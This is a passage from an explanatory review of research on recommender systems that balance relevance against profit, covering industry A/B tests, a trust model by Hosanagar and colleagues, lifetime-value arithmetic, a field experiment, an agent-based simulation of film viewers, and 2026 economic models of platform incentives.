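The 2017 survey grouped research into four areas: price preferences, the balance between relevance and profit, promotions and pricing, and long-term value. In their 2023 review, De Biasio and colleagues kept these and added economic utility modelling, which uses theories of how much an extra purchase is worth to a consumer. One such model multiplies an item's usefulness by ln(1 + quantity), so the first unit is worth 0.69 times the usefulness, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29. This model suits laptops, which few people buy twice in a month, better than nappies, which people buy repeatedly.

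The review shows how little of this research others can check. Of the 21 most-used datasets, only Foodmart included profits, and only 15 of the 135 papers came with code. The review also lists nine A/B tests and four smaller user studies. All reported a gain on some business measure, but most lasted less than three weeks, and firms have little reason to publish failures.

The closest real counterpart in that list to the 2017 simulation is a two-week test with a million users of Alibaba's AliOS app store. Profit rose by 32% while the conversion rate fell by 6%. As in the simulation, the firm sold less often but earned more overall.

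Newer live tests tend to measure gross merchandise value, the total price of everything sold, which doesn't always rise or fall with profit. *Clicks Versus Conversion* (2025) found that changing only a model's training objective significantly changed this figure at an online shop, and that clicks were not a good enough substitute for orders. *Spend Search Where It Pays* (2026) reports that a method that searches for high-value items raised merchandise value from advertising by 1.23% in a five-day test on WeChat Channels, a Chinese video service. At the marketplace Shopee, *OneRank* (2026) raised merchandise value per user by 1.01% in a week and reduced the rate of bad queries, its measure of user experience, by 2.29%. The gain at Shopee came from a better ranking model, so it doesn't show that favouring profitable items is harmless.

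*Multi-channel Uplift Policy Learning* (2026) shows why the choice of measure matters. In a 14-day test on 300,000 items, a new way of allocating marketing spending raised orders by 3.5% and increased the profit margin, but merchandise value fell by 2.6%. The researchers randomised items rather than customers, so some of the extra orders may have replaced purchases of other items in the test.

Other new systems make it easier to adjust the balance between revenue and relevance. *One Model, Two Markets* (2026) describes a model that takes advertisers' bids into account as it generates a list of recommendations. The firm can change how much the bids count without retraining the model. A higher bid never reduces an item's exposure, and unsponsored items keep their order relative to each other.

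Better relevance can also reduce a provider's income. *Balancing Trial and Reorder* (2026) tested a more personalised ranking of shops and restaurants on a delivery platform. In a three-week test across all the platform's countries, advertising revenue fell by 0.43%. The researchers attribute this to the advertising system, which still used an older ranking model.

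## Trust and long-run profit: models, experiments and simulations

The 2017 simulation had no repeat customers. In a real shop, people who keep buying disappointing items may stop following recommendations. A provider that favours profitable items could then earn more this month and less next year.

### When to use trust and when to rebuild it

*Recommended for You* (Hosanagar, Krishnan and Ma, 2008) models this trade-off mathematically. A consumer returns to a firm in every period and buys one product or nothing. Each product has a fixed relevance and a fixed profit margin. The firm recommends one product per period, which makes the consumer more likely to buy it, and the effect is larger when the consumer's trust in the recommendations is high. Trust is high if the consumer bought the recommended product in the previous period, and low otherwise.

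Each product's weight is e raised to the power of its relevance, and buying nothing has a weight of 1. Recommending a product multiplies its weight. The probability of buying a product is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

Suppose product A has a weight of 4 and earns $1, while product B has a weight of 1 and earns $4. Recommending a product multiplies its weight by 10 when trust is high and by 2 when trust is low.

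| Trust now | Recommended | Buys A | Buys B | Expected profit | Chance of high trust next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A | 95% | 2% | $1.05 | 95% |
| High | B | 27% | 67% | $2.93 | 67% |
| Low | A | 80% | 10% | $1.20 | 80% |
| Low | B | 57% | 29% | $1.71 | 29% |

When trust is low, B still earns more immediately, but A is much more likely to restore trust. If the firm values future profit as much as present profit, always recommending A earns an average of $1.06 per period in the long run, and always recommending B earns $2.28. The best policy is to recommend B when trust is high and A when it is low, which earns $2.42.

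Hosanagar and colleagues prove that this pattern holds more generally. When trust is high, the firm should recommend the high-margin product if its margin is large enough, and the more relevant one if the margins are close. When trust is low, a large margin is not always enough. In the extreme case where one product is far more relevant and the other far more profitable, the firm should recommend the relevant one if

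H > ((1 + β) × L − 1/L) / β

where H and L are the multipliers for high and low trust, and β is the present value of a dollar earned in the next period. With L = 2 and β = 0.9, H must be above 3.67. A firm that cares little about the future has a small β, which makes the condition very hard to meet, so it keeps recommending the high-margin product.

The consumer is always best off when the firm recommends the most relevant product. Steering the consumer to a less relevant product can still raise the combined benefit to consumer and firm if the extra margin is large. But when the extra margin is only just large enough to make steering worthwhile for the firm, the firm gains almost nothing and the consumer loses, so the combined benefit falls.

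The model treats a purchase as proof of satisfaction. That is reasonable for products people can judge before buying, such as printer paper, but not for films, which they can judge only afterwards. In the model, a single purchase also restores trust completely, and the consumer never leaves for good. Both assumptions limit the harm a shop suffers from exploiting trust, so the advice to do so when trust is high is probably too optimistic for a real shop.

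### Customer lifetime value

Businesses often describe the same trade-off in terms of customer lifetime value, the total profit a firm expects from a customer, counting later profit at a discount. If a customer brings in the same profit each year, a simple version is

lifetime value = m / (1 − r / (1 + d))

where m is the yearly profit, received at the start of each year, r is the share of customers who stay from one year to the next, and d is the discount rate. With a profit of $10, 80% of customers staying and a discount rate of 10%, a customer is worth $36.67. Suppose profit-aware ranking raises the yearly profit to $12. If 75% of customers stay, the value rises to $37.71, but if only 70% stay, it falls to $33.00. The firm loses money overall once the share who stay drops below 74%.

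Some researchers have built recommender systems that aim directly to increase customers' lifetime value. Using data from a Japanese mobile cartoon service and a Japanese music shop, they identified buying patterns common among the most valuable customers, then recommended items that would lead other customers toward the same patterns. The evaluation relied on simulated purchases, so it could not show whether copying the habits of loyal customers makes other people loyal.

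### A field experiment with real customers

*The impact of profit incentives on the relevance of online recommendations* (Panniello, Hill and Gorgoglione, 2016) reports a randomized online field experiment with real customers on recommendations that balanced accuracy and profit. These recommendations increased purchasing and did not affect consumers' trust.

An earlier manuscript, apparently about the same experiment, gives more detail. *Incorporating Profit Margins into Recommender Systems* (Panniello, Gorgoglione, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2014) compared a profit-based algorithm with a content-based one, which recommends items with features similar to those a customer has liked before. Customers used and bought from the two systems at about the same rate, but the profit-based one earned the firm more. In a survey after the experiment, trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

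The two papers differ on whether purchases rose or held steady, but in both the firm gained without a measurable loss of trust. This is better evidence than a simulation with invented consumers. Relevance still seems to matter for trust, since in the 2014 analysis people who got more accurate and more diverse recommendations trusted the system more. An algorithm that gave up much more accuracy for profit might have had a different result.

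A survey at the end of a trial can also miss a slow decline. Suppose 5% of customers normally leave each month, and profit-aware ranking raises this to 6%. After one month, 95% of customers remain under normal ranking and 94% under profit-aware ranking. A firm would need about 8,000 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. After a year, the figures are 54% and 48%. If people take several months to notice that recommendations have become worse, a one-month trial may find no difference, however many customers take part.

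### The case for simulation

Firms rarely want to run a trial for years, especially one that may drive customers away. *Understanding Longitudinal Dynamics of Recommender Systems with Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation* (2021), by Adomavicius, Leitner, Jannach and colleagues, proposes simulating the consumers instead. Tests on old data use a fixed set of ratings, so they can't capture how people change in response to recommendations. User studies are usually short, often a single session. Long field experiments could work in principle but may be prohibitively expensive, and it is hard to separate the algorithm's effect from people's own habits in choosing items.

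In an agent-based simulation, the researcher writes rules for how each individual, or agent, behaves and how agents influence each other. In each period, the system recommends items, some agents consume one and rate it, and the system learns from the new ratings. The researcher can then rerun the same population with a different algorithm, which is impossible with real people.

Adomavicius and colleagues describe surprising results from earlier simulations. In one, a recommender system became less accurate over time when people relied on it heavily, and people also consumed a narrower range of items. Mixing in popular, non-personalised items helped. Another simulated the kind of rating bias found in the laboratory experiments on displayed predictions, and the distorted ratings made later predictions worse. Adomavicius and colleagues also note that few studies had examined what happens to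 trust when a provider gets the balance between relevance and profit wrong.

### A simulation of 610 film viewers

Ghanem, Leitner and Jannach (2022), in *Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems*, ran such a simulation with 610 consumers, 9,742 films and 1,000 periods. The consumers' initial tastes came from real MovieLens ratings. Each film's profit was drawn at random from a bell curve with a mean of 2.5 and limits of 0 and 5.

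In each period, the provider recommends ten films to each consumer that they have not yet bought. Four strategies rank films by the weighted sum described earlier, with a weight on relevance of 1, 0.9, 0.5 or 0. Because ratings also run from 0 to 5, the weights are easy to interpret. At a weight of 0.9, one extra unit of profit makes up for 0.11 stars of relevance, and at 0.5 it makes up for a full star. A fifth strategy recommends the films with the most ratings.

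Each consumer then goes through these steps:

1. The consumer decides whether to buy. Without social media, the probability equals their trust in the provider, a number between 0 and 1.
2. A consumer who buys picks one film from the list, with films near the top more likely.
3. The consumer's enjoyment equals the film's predicted rating plus a small random error.
4. The consumer compares this with a personal standard. In the main version, the standard is the predicted rating that separates the best quarter of the films still available to them from the rest.
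5. The consumer updates their trust.

Trust depends on two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones:

trust = α / (α + β)

The square of the difference in stars between a film and the standard is added to α if the film is above the standard, and to β if it is below. Suppose someone has α = 60 and β = 40, so trust is 60/100, or 0.60. A film one star below the standard adds 1 to β and reduces trust to 60/101, or 0.594. A film half a star above the standard adds only 0.25 to α, so six such films are needed to bring trust back to 0.60.

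The consumer also has a 10% chance of rating the film they bought. The provider recalculates its predictions every 100 periods, using both the original and new ratings.

### What happened to profit and trust

Without social media, trust rose to between 0.80 and 0.85 when the weight on relevance was 1 or 0.9. At a weight of 0.5, trust was clearly lower and declined over time, and ranking by profit alone produced the lowest trust. People who had lost trust rarely bought anything, so they had few new experiences that could change their minds.

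Weights of 0.5 and 0 produced the most profit at first, then fell behind as people bought less often. By the end, ranking by profit alone had earned about 26% less in total than ranking by relevance alone, while weights of 0.9 and 0.5 had each earned about 20% more. The paper's abstract reports a 20% gain over both pure strategies, but by these figures a weight of 0.9 earned about 62% more than ranking by profit alone.

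The equal totals for 0.9 and 0.5 are misleading if the business continues after period 1,000. At 0.5, much of the profit came early and trust was still falling, so a provider looking only at total profit might not notice the problem.

Ghanem and colleagues then added social media. Consumers sometimes posted a thumbs up or down, most often after very good or very bad experiences, and the share of positive posts became the provider's reputation. The probability of buying moved from the consumer's own trust toward this reputation, up to a limit. This limit was 0.05 for low reliance on social media and 0.5 for high reliance. The table gives total profit compared with ranking by relevance alone.

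| Weight on relevance | No social media | Low reliance | High reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +20% | +20% | +20% |
| 0.5 | +20% | +15% | +9% |
| 0 | −26% | −8% | −17% |

Stronger reliance on social media made a weight of 0.5 less attractive, because unhappy consumers discouraged others. The bottom row is harder to explain, because low reliance reduced the loss from ranking by profit alone from 26% to 8%, even though it can change each purchase probability by at most five percentage points. This drop, which the paper doesn't discuss, is a reason not to take the exact percentages too seriously.

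### How much the assumptions matter

As in the 2017 simulation, the most important assumption is that profits are random. With a weight of 0.9, the recommender mostly chooses between films the consumer would like about equally, so it can raise profit with almost no loss of trust. Ghanem and colleagues point out that a service may have to pay higher royalties for recent films, which consumers may value more. In that case, the same weight would raise profit less or reduce trust more.

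The simulation also favors ranking by relevance, because the same predictions determine the ranking, the consumer's standard and, apart from the random error, how much the consumer enjoys the film. That error is usually within about half a star, whereas the best algorithm in the earlier comparison on song ratings had an RMSE of 0.78. A real provider would disappoint people more often, even if it ignored profit.

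The starting values of α and β are the numbers of films each person had rated above and below their own average. There are about 165 ratings per person, so trust changes slowly at first. For someone with only 20 earlier ratings, the same one-star disappointment would reduce trust from 0.60 to 0.57. How quickly people lose trust therefore depends partly on how many films they rated on MovieLens, which has little to do with how forgiving they are.

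Other assumptions may make ranking by profit look less harmful than it is. The simulation has only one provider, and consumers may buy less but never leave completely. If they could switch to a competitor, low trust would probably reduce profit more. But the provider can't change its strategy during the simulation, so it can't rebuild trust as in the Hosanagar model. A provider that monitored trust and adjusted the weight might do better than any of the fixed strategies.

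Ghanem and colleagues tested one assumption by raising the consumers' standard from the best 25% of available films to the best 15% and the best 5%. With these higher standards, trust was lower and fell faster under strategies that favoured profit, especially steeply for the weight of 0.5 at the highest standard. The order of the strategies by trust stayed much the same, so the general warning about ranking by profit does not depend on one standard.

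### Why the experiment and the simulation differ

The field experiment found no loss of trust, although some strategies in the simulation caused a large one. These results are compatible, because a weight of 0.9 hardly affected trust in the simulation either. If the algorithm in the experiment gave up only a little relevance, both results suggest that a provider can favour profit slightly without consumers minding.

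Timing could also explain the difference. In the simulation, the strategies that favoured profit most were ahead at first, so a provider that stopped the test early would have picked one that later lost money. A field experiment could lead to the same mistake if trust declines slowly.

Real people may also react less than simulated ones. The simulated consumers compare every film with a precise standard and blame the provider whenever it falls short, whereas a real viewer may blame the director or soon forget the film. Only a long experiment that measures trust repeatedly, preferably with several weights on profit, could settle this. Until then, the field result is the better guide to mild profit-awareness over a short period, and the simulation is a good reason not to assume that the same holds for stronger versions or longer periods.

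### Consumers who know about the incentive

The simulated consumers learn only from experience, and their behavior doesn't take into account why the provider recommended something. In two economic models from 2026, consumers know that the provider may be biased.

In Gao and Ma (2026), *Recommendations with Costly Verification*, a platform knows the quality of a product and earns more from it than from a safe alternative. Consumers can accept the platform's recommendation or first check the quality themselves, which takes effort, such as reading outside reviews. Making checking easier never increases false recommendations if the platform decides what to recommend after seeing each product's quality, but it can make recommendations worse if the platform can commit to a policy in advance.

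In one of their examples, 70% of consumers are careful and can check at low cost, while 30% are naive and face a cost 20 times as high on average. While the cost of checking is fairly high, the platform keeps its standards high enough that many careful consumers don't bother to check. Once the cost falls below a certain point, it is no longer worth trying to keep them from checking, and the platform lowers its standards to exploit the naive consumers. The share of bad products among its recommendations of the more profitable type rises from about 28% to 48%, and consumer welfare falls by 6%, even though checking costs less.

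Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr (2026), in *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation*, study what happens when consumers understand how a platform orders its products. The platform sells a familiar product and a new, more profitable one, and it knows which suits each consumer better. If the algorithm is opaque, then in the outcome the platform prefers, it puts the more profitable product first for everyone, so consumers can't tell from the product's position whether it suits them.

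If consumers understand the algorithm, the platform can use the order in which it shows products to persuade them. Suppose the profitable product suits 30% of consumers, and people will buy it without looking further if they think there is at least a 50% chance that it suits them. The platform can put it first for everyone it suits and for three in seven of the others. The product then suits half of those who see it first, which is just enough to persuade them to buy it. Consumers benefit because the platform now shows the familiar product first to many of the people who would prefer it.

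Transparency can also harm consumers. When the profitable product is unlikely to suit people, the platform does better by making first place a bad sign, so that consumers who see the familiar product first also look at the other one. This hurts consumers who don't have time to look beyond the first product, and sometimes other consumers too. Boleslavsky and colleagues also find that the benefit of transparency disappears if the platform can send separate, transparent recommendations, because it then uses those recommendations to persuade people and always puts the profitable product first.

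Both models assume that consumers draw correct conclusions from what they know about the platform. The experiments on displayed ratings give reason to doubt this, because false predictions changed what people were willing to pay. Still, the models show a problem for regulators, because a provider may respond to better-informed consumers by changing what it recommends.

### Long-term value at Taobao and Tmall

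Large firms are also trying to look beyond the next purchase. *DCEO* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system at Alibaba's shopping sites, Taobao and Tmall, that ranks items by their expected effect on what each customer buys or spends over a period of days. This measure is narrower than lifetime value, but it includes purchases made after the current search.

The system has to score individual items, but later spending is measured for each customer. One part of the system combines predictions of clicks, purchases and other actions into a score for each item, with weights that vary by customer and search. Another part estimates how much a customer's later spending would change if the average score of the items they saw rose by a given percentage. The first part learns the weights that produce the largest estimated increase in spending.

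They use an average because totals can be misleading. If the site stops showing items people dislike, customers may browse for longer and end up disliking more items in total, even though they dislike a smaller share of what they see.

The system raised total sales value by 0.36% compared with a conventional score based on sales value. The test ran for 41 days, longer than most of the profit-aware tests in the 2023 review, and even a small percentage matters on sites of this size. But Zhang and colleagues measured spending, which can rise because customers find better products or because they buy more expensive ones.
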